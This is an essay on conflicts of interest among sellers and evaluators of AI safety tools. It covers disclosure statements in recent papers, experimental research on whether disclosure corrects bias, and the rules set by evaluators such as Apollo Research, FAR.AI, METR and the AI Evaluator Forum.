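*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) discloses much more than a list of employers. The paper recommends eighteen areas of work for governments, companies and researchers. Three of its twelve authors work for Irregular, which tests AI models before release, and several others for the research organisation RAND.

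The disclosure states that Irregular sells red-teaming, model evaluation, security assessment and auditing. It lists four of the paper's recommendations that match those services: specifications for top-tier red-teaming, protocols for auditing AI companies and systems, partnerships between government and industry, and wider security standards. The authors acknowledge that Irregular's market could grow if governments or companies adopted these recommendations. The disclosure also states that Irregular's founders, Dan Lahav and Omer Nevo, hold equity.

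The disclosure also states that Irregular's staff helped design the research, including the interviews and the expert workshop, and wrote or reviewed parts of the text.

Everett Smith, another author, is co-founder and chief operating officer of Watertight AI, a start-up that builds tools for monitoring AI agents. The disclosure links his company to the recommendations on risk management for agents, permissions for agents, and formal verification (mathematical proof that software has a given property). It says these recommendations are in Chapter 4, but they are in Chapter 5. Readers can still find them because the disclosure also names them.

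The disclosure has bigger problems than a wrong chapter number. It omits the size of the founders' stakes, although each percentage point of Irregular's equity was worth about $4.5 million at the company's 2025 valuation. Smith worked on the paper while at RAND, but the disclosure does not state when his interest in Watertight began or whether he owns shares. It does not mention Nicole Nichols, an author from the security company Palo Alto Networks, so readers cannot tell whether she had anything relevant to declare. It also does not cover the experts who scored the proposals, although seven of the fourteen people at the workshop came from industry.

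RAND handled the conflicts through its own review process. It gave independent reviewers the full disclosure before they read the paper and required them to disclose anything that might bias their own opinions. According to the disclosure, none of the reviewers had a financial interest in organisations that the recommendations could affect.

RAND put two questions to them:

- Did the method, including the interviews, the workshop and the scoring, contain features that could systematically favour the authors with conflicts?
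- Were the recommendations proportionate to the evidence, and did the evidence support them?

The question about method is less common. A reviewer who checks only whether the evidence supports the conclusions may miss bias in how the researchers gathered it. But the disclosure does not include the reviewers' answers or any changes they prompted, so readers do not learn what the check found. Gekker and colleagues add that reviewers examine a paper more closely when they know about its authors' conflicts, a claim that experiments can test.

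Because the disclosure names the recommendations, readers can look up how each one scored. Workshop participants rated the importance of each proposal from 1 to 5. The researchers converted those ratings to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, and averaged them. They then calculated cost-effectiveness as:

average importance / (average effort × (existing projects + 1))

The four recommendations that match Irregular's services scored as follows:

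| Recommendation | Importance | Cost-effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Auditing protocols | 36.83 (8th) | 1.74 (2nd) |
| Red-teaming specifications | 18.00 (outside the top ten) | 1.27 (3rd) |
| Security standards | 32.50 (outside the top ten) | 0.54 (8th) |
| Partnerships between government and industry | 38.50 (6th) | 0.17 (outside the top ten) |

Red-teaming ranked high because the experts expected it to take little effort, or because the researchers found few existing projects, or both. Its rank was also sensitive to individual ratings, because a rating of 5 adds 100 points and a 4 adds only 10. If all fourteen participants scored red-teaming, changing one rating from 5 to 4 would have cut its importance from 18.0 to about 11.6 and its cost-effectiveness from 1.27 to about 0.82, moving it from third place to fifth. If fewer participants scored it, both figures would have fallen further.

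This does not show that Irregular influenced the ranking. The same conversion applied to every proposal, the participants scored independently, and seven other experts estimated the effort. Red-teaming would also have stayed in the top ten after that change. But the choice of scoring scale matters, so readers have reason to ask who made it. The disclosure states that Irregular helped design the method, but not whether that included the scale or the count of existing projects.

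Gekker and colleagues acknowledge other weaknesses in the method. They recruited experts through professional networks, which may have biased the sample, and only five of the thirty people they invited to the first interviews took part. Those interviews helped produce the initial list of 60 proposals, so a company that helps run such interviews could affect which proposals reach the vote, even if it has no control over the scores.

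### Admitting what cannot be fixed

*IB²* (Stenstrom, Vasantharajan and Sathianathan, 2026) gives the clearest account of the remaining effects of a conflict of interest. It tests eleven AI systems on office tasks such as reading documents and querying databases. All three authors work for Iterate.ai, which sells AI systems to businesses, and some of the tested systems come from its competitors. The test does not measure safety, but Iterate.ai is in the same position as a company that ranks rival safety monitors.

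Stenstrom and colleagues left Iterate.ai's own products out of the ranking, but they explain that this does not remove the company's influence on the questions. Iterate.ai built the test against its own systems, as an internal check before releasing products, so the tasks may reflect what the company considers important or does well.

The disclosure covers money and control in unusual detail. Iterate.ai paid for the study, including $245.99 for running the models, and no seller of a tested system provided free or discounted access. None of those sellers learned of the test beforehand or had a chance to respond before publication. An Iterate.ai employee controlled the questions held back for later checks, and the company used them all in this study, so nobody can now use them to confirm the results on unseen material.

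Stenstrom and colleagues also list the threats to their results in a table. For each threat, they give the probable direction of the bias, its size if they can estimate it, what they did about it, and what risk remains. They put the conflict of interest at the top and say that no design could remove it. This format helps readers judge whether to adjust a score up or down, which they could not do from a statement like "this may have affected our results."

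Even so, the company keeps its questions and answers private, and the authors concede that readers cannot check the scores. They do not report whether they own shares in Iterate.ai. They also withheld the name of one service used to run a model, because its terms forbid benchmarking. Sellers of safety tools could face similar contract terms, in which case a disclosure should describe the restriction even if it cannot name the other party.

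### Scoring a disclosure

Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, proposes a way to score disclosures as part of a broader code for AI safety research. The code has eight principles, and one of them covers complete reporting, conflicts of interest and the correction of errors. Navaie scores the conflict-of-interest part from 0 to 2:

- **0:** The paper discloses neither funding nor conflicts, and it does not acknowledge any special access.
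- **1:** The paper gives basic information on funding or conflicts but does not mention special access that would make the work hard to repeat.
- **2:** The paper names all its funding and relevant conflicts, and describes any access that an independent researcher would not have.

The access requirement is a useful addition to ordinary financial disclosure rules. A company may test its monitor on customers' private records or an unreleased model. Outsiders without the same access cannot repeat the test, however honest the company is about its finances.

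A scorer may use only the paper, its appendices and material the authors link to. An offer to provide something "on request" does not count unless the authors explain how to get it. If the evidence is unclear, the scorer gives the lower mark so that a well-known research group does not earn credit through its reputation.

Navaie tried the code on eight influential papers, including OpenAI's report on GPT-4 and Anthropic's paper on Constitutional AI, a method of training a model with written principles. Every group of papers averaged 0.00 on the principle that includes conflicts of interest. That principle also covers reporting failed results and correcting errors, and Navaie gives no separate scores for the three, so the average does not show whether any of the papers disclosed a conflict.

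Another score in the same audit suggests the problem lay elsewhere. Every group averaged 1.00 on the principle about how decision makers should use a result, where a score of 1 requires "basic disclosure". That disclosure would also earn a 1 on the conflict-of-interest scale, so either the zeros came mainly from the other two parts of the combined principle, or the scoring was inconsistent.

A separate pilot study found that one of ten papers met a standard for transparency and disclosure (10%, 95% confidence interval 1.8% to 40.4%). This measure too covers more than conflicts of interest. None of the ten papers cited an independent check of its central claim. If this holds in a larger sample, disclosure matters more, because readers often have only the authors' own evidence.

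Navaie did most of the scoring in the audit and all of it in the pilot. In the audit, a second person scored three of the eight papers and agreed with him on 83% of the marks. Navaie presents this as a sign that others can use the scale, and plans a study of at least 30 papers with two scorers. He also discloses, as his own code requires, that the audit was done in-house, but the paper has no statement about its funding.

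An author can score 2 on the scale by naming every conflict without explaining which conclusions would be profitable. Gekker and colleagues did explain this, and a scale for companies that sell safety tools should give credit for it.

### A weak and a strong disclosure

Suppose an invented company, Quillmark, publishes a test of its monitor for AI agents. A weak disclosure might read:

> The authors are employees of Quillmark, which develops tools for AI safety. They declare no other competing interests.

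Both sentences could be accurate, and on Navaie's scale they would probably earn a 1. But readers would not learn that two of the authors own much of the company, that the paper recommends a law that would help it, or that the authors wrote the test themselves. A strong disclosure for the same study might read:

> Quillmark paid for this study. Two of us, the company's founders, own 31% and 12% of its shares. The third author receives a salary and owns no shares. Investors valued Quillmark at $40 million in March, and the monitor tested here is its only product. We would gain if readers believed that the monitor catches 90% of bad runs, that it outperforms the two rival products in our comparison, or that the law should require companies to monitor AI agents, as we recommend in our conclusion. Quillmark has also asked legislators to pass such a law. We chose the types of bad behaviour to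 test, wrote the scenarios and selected the rival products. We set the alarm threshold before running the test and did not change it afterwards. In an earlier test, reported in the appendix, the monitor caught only 71% of bad runs. A university group with no shares in Quillmark decided which runs were bad, without seeing the monitor's alarms. We paid the group a fixed fee and had no power to stop it from publishing. Because we wrote the scenarios, the test may still favour the failures that our monitor was built to catch. This probably makes our detection rate too high, but we do not know by how much. In our test 5% of runs were bad, and about 70% of alarms were for bad runs. If only one run in 1,000 were bad, that figure would fall to about 4%. Other researchers can use the monitor and the scenarios for free, but our contracts forbid us to share the customer records that we used to develop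 the monitor.

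## What experiments show about disclosure

Quillmark's strong disclosure would tell readers what its founders stood to gain, but not how much to discount their claims. Daylian Cain, in his dissertation *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, argues that disclosure corrects for bias only under three conditions. Readers must be able to estimate how much the interest has distorted the advice, be able to remove that distortion from their own judgement, and correct any harm the disclosure itself does. Researchers have tested these conditions on students, doctors and peer reviewers.

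### Advice about coins and houses

In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore assigned each of 147 students to one of two roles. Estimators saw six jars of coins, each for about ten seconds from about three feet away, and guessed the value of the coins in each. They earned more the closer their guesses were. Advisers examined the jars closely, knew that each held between $10 and $30, and gave an estimator a written suggestion.

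Some advisers earned more when the estimate was accurate. The others earned more the further it exceeded the true value, up to $5.50 if it was over $5 too high. About half of the estimators advised by this second group saw a note in large bold type that explained the adviser's incentive. The rest knew nothing about the incentive.

Advisers who gained from accuracy suggested $16.48 on average. Those who gained from high estimates suggested $20.16 when their incentive was secret and $24.16 when the estimator knew about it. Each adviser also gave a private estimate, with a bonus for accuracy, so the researchers could measure how much advisers exaggerated. Those who gained from high estimates added $3.32 to their private estimates without disclosure and $7.10 with it.

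Estimators who saw the note departed further from the advice, by an average of $7.64 rather than $5.17, though that difference could be due to chance. The difference was too small to offset the extra exaggeration, and their average error rose from $5.14 to $6.69.

Cain points out a flaw in this experiment. People tended to underestimate the jars' value, so inflated advice was sometimes closer to the truth. With disclosure, the average estimate was $18.14, close to the true average of $18.16. But individual guesses were further off, some too high and others too low.

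He and his colleagues therefore ran a second experiment, in which 261 people either estimated the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh or advised the estimators. Estimators had detailed descriptions of the houses and kept the same adviser throughout. Advisers also knew the tax valuations and the prices of comparable homes. In the disclosure group, advisers with a conflict had to write by hand that they earned more if the estimate was high. The houses had sold for an average of $190,384.

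| | No conflict | Hidden conflict | Disclosed conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average suggestion | $204,331 | $236,138 | $255,394 |
| Amount added to adviser's private estimate | $1,142 | $31,351 | $51,562 |
| Estimators' discount | $614 | $11,216 | $25,609 |
| Average estimate | $202,529 | $221,209 | $229,605 |
| Estimators' pay per house | $1.86 | $1.37 | $0.87 |

This time, estimators who knew about the conflict discounted the advice by about $14,400 more than those who didn't know, a statistically significant difference. But their advisers' suggestions were about $19,300 higher. The rise in the average estimate could be due to chance, but the fall in estimators' pay was statistically significant. The conflict cost them 49 cents per house, and disclosing it cost them another 50 cents.

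Before the third and fourth rounds, everyone learned the true price of the previous house. This feedback did not noticeably help the estimators, although they had only two rounds to learn from it.

Cain and his colleagues propose two reasons why disclosure led advisers to exaggerate more. One is strategic exaggeration, in which advisers inflate their advice because they expect listeners to discount it. The other is moral licence, in which advisers feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned. The coin and house experiments can't separate these explanations. In *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011) studied each mechanism directly.

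People who sell AI safety tools can't inflate a test result as easily as a student can write down a larger number, but either mechanism could still affect how they design a test and describe its results.

### Why a warning does not cancel the advice

People find it hard to ignore a number once they have heard it, an effect psychologists call anchoring. Cain describes a mock trial in which the jurors' median award was $15 million when the plaintiff suggested damages of $15 million to $50 million, and $50 million when the plaintiff suggested $50 million to $150 million. The plaintiff's interest was obvious, and the judge had told the jurors that the lawyers' recommendations were not evidence.

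Cain and Moore tested warnings on 112 students. They asked questions such as how many people live in the United States, and suggested answers that were 50% too high or 50% too low. They told one group that the suggestion came from someone who wanted a high answer, a second that it came from someone who wanted a low one, a third that it was random, and a fourth that its source might have wanted to influence them in either direction. The suggestions strongly affected the students' answers, but the warnings made no significant difference.

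Readers may also misunderstand how money affects advice. According to Cain, most people assume a biased expert is lying, but research suggests that bias is more often unintentional. Someone who meets a sincere founder of a safety company may therefore see no reason to discount what she says.

Some experiments have found that disclosure helps. Cain and Banker (2020) argue in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* that many of these experiments make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. The objection is plausible, but Cain has an intellectual stake in it because he ran several of the experiments that found the opposite.

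Robertson repeated and extended the coin-jar experiment in *Biased Advice*, and argues that a duty to disclose can hurt laypeople by making the advice they receive worse. Cain's advisers, however, were anonymous and had no reputation to protect beyond a few rounds. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy studied advisers who had to consider their reputations. They warn that mandatory disclosure can make the problem worse, and suggest that it may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients. Sellers of AI safety tools often compete, but reputation restrains them only if customers eventually find out which claims were false.

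### Pressure to follow the advice

A disclosure can also make advice harder to refuse. Suppose a consultant recommends a monitor to a client and mentions that she will earn a commission. The client may trust the recommendation less, but he also knows that refusing it will cost her money. *The Burden of Disclosure*, by Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, reports six experiments which found that disclosure could reduce trust in advice while increasing the pressure to follow it. The pressure was weaker when the disclosure came from someone other than the adviser, or when it was not common knowledge between the adviser and the recipient.

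The client may also worry that rejecting the advice will sound like an accusation. Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found in *Insinuation Anxiety* that this worry persisted whether the adviser volunteered the disclosure or the law required it, and whether the conflict was large or small, but that it diminished when the information came from an outside source.

In other settings, disclosure increases trust. Sah, Malaviya and Thompson (2018) found in *Conflict of interest disclosure as an expertise cue* that people could take a blogger's disclosure as a sign of expertise and find the blogger more persuasive. The effect was weaker when people thought carefully about the disclosure. A founder who discloses her shares in an interpretability company could give the same impression. She may well be an expert, but the shares are not evidence that her product works.

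Sah (2023), in *The paradox of disclosure*, reviews both effects and argues for policies that resolve conflicts of interest instead of only disclosing them. The pressure to comply probably matters more in a sales meeting than in a published paper, since someone reading alone can reject a paper's advice without offending anyone.

### Doctors reading about drug trials

Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues (2012), in *A randomized study of how physicians interpret research funding disclosures*, tested whether doctors take funding into account when they read trial reports. Doctors have more training than Cain's students, and they have no adviser to please when reading a report. Of the 503 internal medicine specialists approached, 269 took part and assessed descriptions of invented trials of three invented drugs. The descriptions differed in the trial's rigour and its stated funding. Some mentioned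 no funder, some named the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), and some named a drug company in which the lead author had a financial interest.

Kesselheim and colleagues found that doctors thought company-funded trials were less rigorous, had less confidence in them and were less willing to prescribe the drugs tested. They had the most confidence in NIH-funded trials, according to a summary from the medical journal NEJM. The doctors did notice differences in rigour, but company funding lowered their opinion of a trial regardless of its quality.

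The Cochrane review suggests that giving company trials somewhat less weight may be justified even when their methods look good, but the doctors had no way of knowing how much less.

The participants also knew that the trials were invented and that the study was about funding disclosures, according to NEJM's *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012). Two later experiments hid their purpose, and neither found a clear effect.

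Buffel du Vaure, Boutron and colleagues (2014), in *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, had 354 French general practitioners each read an abstract from one of 75 real company-funded trials with favourable conclusions. On a scale from 0 to 10, doctors who saw both the funder and the authors' financial interests were 0.4 points less confident in the conclusions than doctors who saw neither (95% confidence interval from 1.3 points less to 0.4 points more). The experiment was only large enough to detect a big effect, so disclosure may still have reduced confidence slightly.

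Tijdink, Smulders and colleagues (2019), in *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, sent Dutch psychiatrists an abstract about an invented drug, and 395 completed the survey. The psychiatrists rated the abstract's credibility at 4.64 out of 10 when it disclosed company funding and 4.76 when it did not, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Yet their average agreement that drug companies can influence study results was 8.0 out of 10. They evidently believed that funding could matter in general but did not apply that belief to this abstract.

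They rated an abstract less credible when the new drug beat the existing treatment (4.29) than when it did not (5.10).

### Peer reviewers at a medical journal

John, Loewenstein and colleagues (2019), in *Effect of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review*, suspected that earlier experiments had exaggerated the effect of disclosure. Participants who see several abstracts with different disclosures may notice the differences more than someone who reviews one paper. They may also know they are supposed to distrust company funding. John and colleagues therefore ran a trial at a real journal, *Annals of Emergency Medicine*.

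The trial covered 1,480 manuscripts and 838 reviewers between 2014 and 2018. A computer randomly decided whether each manuscript's first reviewer would receive the authors' conflict-of-interest disclosures, then alternated for later reviewers, so that informed and uninformed reviewers could be compared on the same paper. The main analysis used the 888 manuscripts that had at least one review of each kind.

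| Score out of 5 | Informed | Uninformed | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall, all papers | 2.74 | 2.70 | 0.04 (−0.05 to 0.14) |
| Overall, papers with a disclosed conflict | 2.96 | 2.85 | 0.11 (−0.05 to 0.26) |
| Overall, papers with commercial funding | 2.88 | 2.85 | 0.03 (−0.24 to 0.30) |
| Quality of methods, all papers | 2.88 | 2.80 | 0.08 (0.00 to 0.16) |
| Conclusions supported by results, all papers | 2.97 | 2.88 | 0.09 (0.00 to 0.18) |

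In an earlier study, the journal's editors typically said that a difference of 0.4 points would change their decision on a paper. Every interval in the table excludes an effect that large. The informed reviewers were, if anything, slightly more generous.

Most reviewers had read the disclosures, since 78% of those who answered a later survey remembered seeing them. Reviewers were also confident that they could use the information. When asked whether they knew how it should affect their evaluation, they averaged 3.93 on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). They were less sure that a typical reviewer would know this, with an average of 3.19.

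These results contradict the claim in *AI Security Priorities* that reviewers examine "methodology and conclusions" more closely when they know about authors' conflicts. The paper attributes this claim to research but names no study. John and colleagues compared reviewers' scores for both, and neither was lower when reviewers knew about the conflicts. Reviewers could have looked harder and found nothing wrong, or put their doubts in written comments, which the researchers did not analyse. But 81% of the informed reviewers who answered a question about their written reports said the disclosure had not affected those reports at all.

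RAND's procedure may still have worked better than the journal's. The journal sent reviewers a list of relationships and no instructions. John and colleagues think the lack of guidance may explain their result, since reviewers could not know whether to reject a conflicted paper, check its methods more carefully or consult another expert. RAND's reviewers had specific questions to answer and a list, from Gekker and colleagues, of the recommendations that could be profitable. The trial shows that RAND had little reason to expect much from disclosure alone, but it tested neither the questions nor the list, so it doesn't show that RAND's review was ineffective.

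The trial has other limits. It took place at one journal, where reviewers don't learn authors' names, and only 115 manuscripts disclosed commercial funding. Many of the other "conflicts" were grants from governments, universities or non-profits, which a reviewer could reasonably ignore.

### Who can use a disclosure

Cain thinks disclosure should help people who know from experience how much to discount advice, such as institutional investors, seasoned lawyers and managers in government agencies. Patients and home buyers rarely have that experience. Among buyers of AI safety tools, large AI developers come closest to having it, because they may have used several monitors and can compare each seller's claims with how the product performed. A legislator who hears from only one seller, once, can't make that comparison. Cain also warns that advisers may learn from experience to manipulate their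 customers more effectively.

A less experienced reader can still use a disclosure that includes facts about the test. In Cain's experiments, participants learned from the notes that the adviser wanted a high estimate, but not how much the adviser had exaggerated. In its strong disclosure, Quillmark states how common bad runs were in its test. A customer can then allow for how her own agents differ from those tested, without guessing how much owning shares affected the founders' judgement.

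Editors and large buyers can also use disclosures to decide which claims to check first. John and colleagues suggest that editors could send a paper with serious conflicts to an extra reviewer or an expert in research methods. A company choosing between monitors could likewise spend its testing budget on the claims that would earn the seller the most.

Researchers can use disclosures to measure bias across many studies, as the Cochrane reviewers did, even if individual readers can't correct for it. In the United States, the Physician Payments Sunshine Act requires makers of drugs and medical devices to report certain payments to doctors and teaching hospitals. The government publishes these payments in a searchable database called Open Payments. A patient who looks up her doctor there learns about the payments from an outside source, and in Sah's experiments, disclosure from an outside source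 reduced the pressure to comply. Those experiments did not test whether the database has changed what doctors prescribe or what companies pay.

A duty to disclose may also change behaviour before any reader sees the result. John and colleagues suggest that researchers who know they will have to disclose a conflict might avoid a financial relationship, tone down their recommendations or emphasise the limits of their work. Cain suggests that people might instead arrange their affairs to avoid having to disclose, even if this leaves them worse off. For example, the founder of a safety company might put her shares in her brother's name, where a rule like the Public Health Service's would not count them.

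## Rules that limit the interest itself

A founder who discloses her shares still owns them. Stronger rules reduce what she can gain or bar her from certain decisions. They range roughly from recusal, the weakest, to divestment, the strongest. Many of the examples come from third-party evaluators, organisations outside an AI developer that test its models or safety practices, because several have published their rules.

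### Recusal and fixed fees

In November 2025 Apollo Research published what it called "some details" of its internal policy on conflicts of interest. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) contains four rules:

- Apollo refuses work if the payment depends on the outcome.
- It refuses grants and investments from organisations whose models it tests or expects to test, and accepts only the fee for the work.
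- It recuses anyone with a financial interest in an organisation from the evaluation of that organisation.
- It refuses work that would misrepresent its research or its results.

Recusal removes the most obvious conflicts. An Apollo employee who owns shares in OpenAI can't take part in judging how well an OpenAI model did. Under the published wording, she could still test an Anthropic model, although a bad result for Anthropic might raise the value of her OpenAI shares. Recusal also doesn't address the interest everyone at Apollo has in keeping its clients.

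A rule requiring fixed fees prevents a client from offering a bonus for a clean report, but the client can still hire a different evaluator next year. An evaluator known for harsh reports could therefore lose work.

Apollo's ban on grants and investments covers money that a developer might give to win goodwill. Goodfire accepted $1 million from Anthropic, so Apollo's rule would bar it from evaluating Anthropic's models. Apollo's promise not to misrepresent results concerns its conduct and does not change its financial interest.

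### A cap on income from AI developers

FAR.AI, a non-profit research group that also does consulting, limits how much it earns from the companies it might have to criticise. FAR.AI's *We are committed to transparency* caps revenue from for-profit AI developers at 10% of total annual revenue. The cap includes money from charities acting on a developer's behalf. If FAR.AI took in $10 million a year, it could lose at most $1 million by offending every developer at once, a loss it would probably survive.

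To stay under its cap on income from AI developers, FAR.AI has to raise at least $9 elsewhere for every $1 it earns from them. A non-profit with generous donors can do that, but a company that sells monitors mainly to AI developers would have to give up most of its business to adopt the same cap. The cap also applies to the whole organisation, so a small team inside it could still do all its work for one client.

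FAR.AI charges developers market rates where it can, because it does not want to subsidise private companies. Apollo also asks clients to pay fair market value. Both policies avoid spending donors' money on work for rich companies, but the fees also give each organisation a financial reason to keep its clients. FAR.AI's cap limits that incentive, whereas Apollo's four rules set no limit on the share of its income that comes from developers.

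A cap does not solve the problem of confidentiality. FAR.AI keeps the right to publish findings that reveal no confidential information, and says it has turned down contracts that restricted its rights. It may delay publication to prevent harm, for example until a developer has fixed a vulnerability, but not to protect a company from its competitors. It also signs non-disclosure agreements, which often prevent it from discussing tests of unreleased models, but it promises never to sign one that would stop it from commenting freely on publicly available models.

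### Apollo Research becomes a company

Apollo began as a project of a fiscal sponsor, an established charity that handles money and legal duties for projects without their own charitable status. In January 2026, eight weeks after publishing its four rules, Apollo announced that it would leave the sponsor and become a public benefit corporation. It said that demand for its evaluations was growing and that a non-profit would struggle to meet that demand (Apollo Research, 2026). It also expected AI safety to become a large market, which is part of Hobbhahn's argument for selling safety products.

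Apollo set up a separate team to turn its research into products, starting with tools to monitor AI agents. It also planned to expand its research, and philanthropy would continue to pay for some of that research and for its governance work. Separating the teams can protect researchers from sales targets and customers' complaints. But both teams still belong to the same shareholders, who gain from a successful product whichever team built it.

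Credit rating agencies provide some evidence that distance from sales matters. *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites research by Griffin and Tang on the ratings of complex debt securities. At the agency they studied, an internal surveillance team judged the securities more accurately than the more business-oriented team that rated them, and the gap between the two teams' assessments predicted later downgrades. Separating the teams had preserved a more accurate opinion inside the agency, but investors relied on the rating from the business-oriented team.

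Apollo also reserved the third and sixth seats on its board as "mission seats". The directors who hold them must be independent of Apollo and its funders, and have a special mandate that lets them put the mission ahead of other considerations. The first director to hold one is Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

When Apollo made the announcement, its board had three seats, so Kokotajlo had one vote in three. If the board grew to five, the mission director would have one vote in five, and adding a second mission director in a sixth seat would bring their share back to a third. Mission directors could not outvote the others at any of these sizes, and the announcement mentions no veto. They can ask awkward questions and make it harder for the other directors to drift from the mission without noticing. Apollo said it was still working on further safeguards.

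The conversion raised another conflict, over the intellectual property Apollo had developed as a non-profit. Donors had helped pay for the research, and the new company's shareholders would profit from it. If the company had acquired the property for less than it was worth, its shareholders would have gained at the charity's expense. Apollo hired an outside firm to value the property, and the company bought it at that price. Apollo said it had discussed a possible conversion publicly since 2023 and had been open about it with the foundations that funded it.

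An outside valuation is better than a price set by the buyer, but the valuer has to guess what early research will eventually earn, and any gain above the price belongs to the company's shareholders. Apollo did not publish the price in its announcement, so donors could not judge it from that. Apollo planned to spend the non-profit's remaining money on the same mission, for example by supporting the science of evaluation, but had not settled the details.

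### Testing a developer and selling it a monitor

Apollo's four published rules do not cover the case where it evaluates a company's models and also sells that company a monitor. This could happen because Apollo announced that it would continue to evaluate frontier developers' models and that its product team would prioritize companies at the frontier of developing or using AI agents.

The ban on grants and investments would not prevent this conflict, because buying a monitor is neither. Recusal would not help either, since it applies to an individual's interest in the company being evaluated, and this conflict comes from Apollo's own sales. The payment rule applies to the evaluation fee, and a monitoring contract signed six months later need not formally depend on the result.

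The conflict could bias Apollo's judgement in either direction. Before a sale, a report that an agent deceives its users gives the developer a reason to buy a monitor, so Apollo would gain from an alarming result. After a sale, a harsh report might cost Apollo a contract worth more than the evaluation. And if the developer argued that its agent was safe because it ran under Apollo's monitor, Apollo would be assessing its own product.

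Apollo has published only part of its policy, and the full version may deal with all this. A short public rule could forbid Apollo to sell monitors to a developer while evaluating that developer's models and for a year or two afterwards, or it could require another evaluator to examine any safety claim that relies on Apollo's monitor. Financial regulation offers a precedent. Duflo and colleagues note that two American laws, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 and the later Dodd-Frank reform, restrict the other services that auditors or credit rating agencies can offer the firms they assess.

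### Refusing payment

METR, a non-profit that studies whether developers might lose control of their AI agents, goes further than a cap. Its *Featured Research* states that it accepts no compensation for its assessments of frontier AI risks. METR also says it has not accepted funding from AI companies, and it refuses donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies. Its money comes from foundations, individuals, the UK's AI Security Institute and a small contract with the European AI Office.

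METR accepts free access to models and a large number of free tokens, the units of text by which developers charge for using a model. It uses them for its general research and engineering as well as for evaluations. This arrangement means METR doesn't depend on a developer for salaries, but if a developer withdrew the access and tokens, METR would have to find the money to replace them or do less research.

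A developer's permission can matter more to an outside evaluator than the developer's money. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that, without uniform rules, outside evaluators face an imbalance of power with the companies they assess. METR's pilot assessment of several companies illustrates the problem. METR wrote in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that it had tried not to invite obvious comparisons between companies on capabilities or safety, but that it stood by its conclusions.

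According to a reader who commented on the report, METR acknowledged in a footnote that companies could leave the process at any time without anyone knowing, that it set a "relatively high bar" before objecting to redactions, and that it held back some unflattering claims to preserve working relationships. METR had no fee at stake, but it could still lose access to models and internal information. Refusing payment cannot remove that interest, because an evaluator needs access to assess anything.

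Under METR's policy, however, donors pay for work that benefits some of the richest companies in the world, which is the subsidy that FAR.AI wants to avoid. The policy also suits only organisations that can raise donations, because a company that sells a monitor must charge somebody for it.

### Dan Hendrycks and Gray Swan

Dan Hendrycks, who leads the Center for AI Safety, divested his shares in Gray Swan during the debate over SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of large AI models. The lobbying arm of his centre had helped draft the bill. Gray Swan sells tests of AI models' safeguards and launched publicly in July 2024, while the legislature was considering the bill.

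Three days after the launch, Pirate Wires (2024), an American news site, reported that Hendrycks might have a significant conflict of interest. It argued that Gray Swan's tools seemed well placed to supply the audit data that the bill would require. Six days later, Gray Swan (2024) announced that Hendrycks would divest his entire stake "to avoid even the appearance of a financial conflict". He would stay on as an unpaid adviser without equity.

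Gray Swan denied that the conflict was real. It took no position on SB 1047 and said its products were not designed to satisfy the bill's auditing requirements, and never would be. If it kept that promise, the bill would have brought it little direct business. But the statement was not legally binding, so Gray Swan could have changed its plans if the law had created new customers. Even without selling compliance audits, it might have benefited if the bill had made companies spend more on safety testing.

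Hendrycks's divestment made it unnecessary to settle that argument, because he would no longer gain as a shareholder from any effect the bill had on Gray Swan. He divested before the bill's outcome was known. Fortune (2024) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September.

The blog Astral Codex Ten valued the Gray Swan equity that Hendrycks gave up at about $20 million and treated this as proof that he is hard to corrupt. The figure is rough because Gray Swan had only just launched. Divestment also does not remove loyalty or a wish to be proved right. Hendrycks remained an adviser to Gray Swan and presumably still wanted it to do well, and he still had an interest in the success of the bill he had worked for.

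Divestment was easier for Hendrycks than it would be for a founder who runs her company, because he could keep his main job at the Center for AI Safety and advise Gray Swan without pay.

### The AI Evaluator Forum's standard

These policies differ so much that a reader would have to study each evaluator's rules separately. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, tried to set common minimum terms with a standard called AEF-1. Transluce, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems and investigates incidents, founded and chairs the Forum. Transluce's *Governance* dates AEF-1 to December 2025 and describes it as a standard and a checklist.

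The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman (2026) quotes several of its conditions in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*. The company whose system is being tested must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator. The evaluator must clearly disclose potential conflicts of interest, including any equity a competitor of that company holds in the evaluator. One item on the checklist is whether anyone working on the evaluation "simultaneously" works for the company or its direct competitors.

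The Forum went further in September 2026, after several AI companies had called for outside evaluators to work inside them. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) is an open letter with more than 100 signatories. On money, it asks that embedded evaluators:

- are not owned or governed by frontier AI companies;
- have no "other significant commercial business" with them;
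- accept no payment or other reward that depends on their findings;
- have funding arrangements that protect them if a company dislikes their conclusions.

The letter also asks for full editorial control, limits on non-disclosure agreements, protection from retaliatory lawsuits, and access equivalent to that of a company's highly privileged employees. It asks companies to embed several evaluators and let them report where they disagree, which would make a lenient evaluator easier to spot.

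The condition on other business would fill the gap in Apollo's published rules. OpenAI named Apollo one of its embedded assessors in November 2026. If OpenAI also bought Apollo's monitor, the two would have other commercial business and would have to argue that it was not significant. Kokotajlo signed the letter in a personal capacity, eight months after Apollo named him its first mission director.

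The Forum's members have an interest in these rules. Some signatories run organisations that could do the work, including Transluce, which OpenAI also chose in November. Such organisations know best what access an evaluator needs, and most of the letter's conditions restrict them as well as the developers. But they gain if every frontier company has to embed an evaluator, and they help decide who counts as independent.

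### Bak-Coleman's objections

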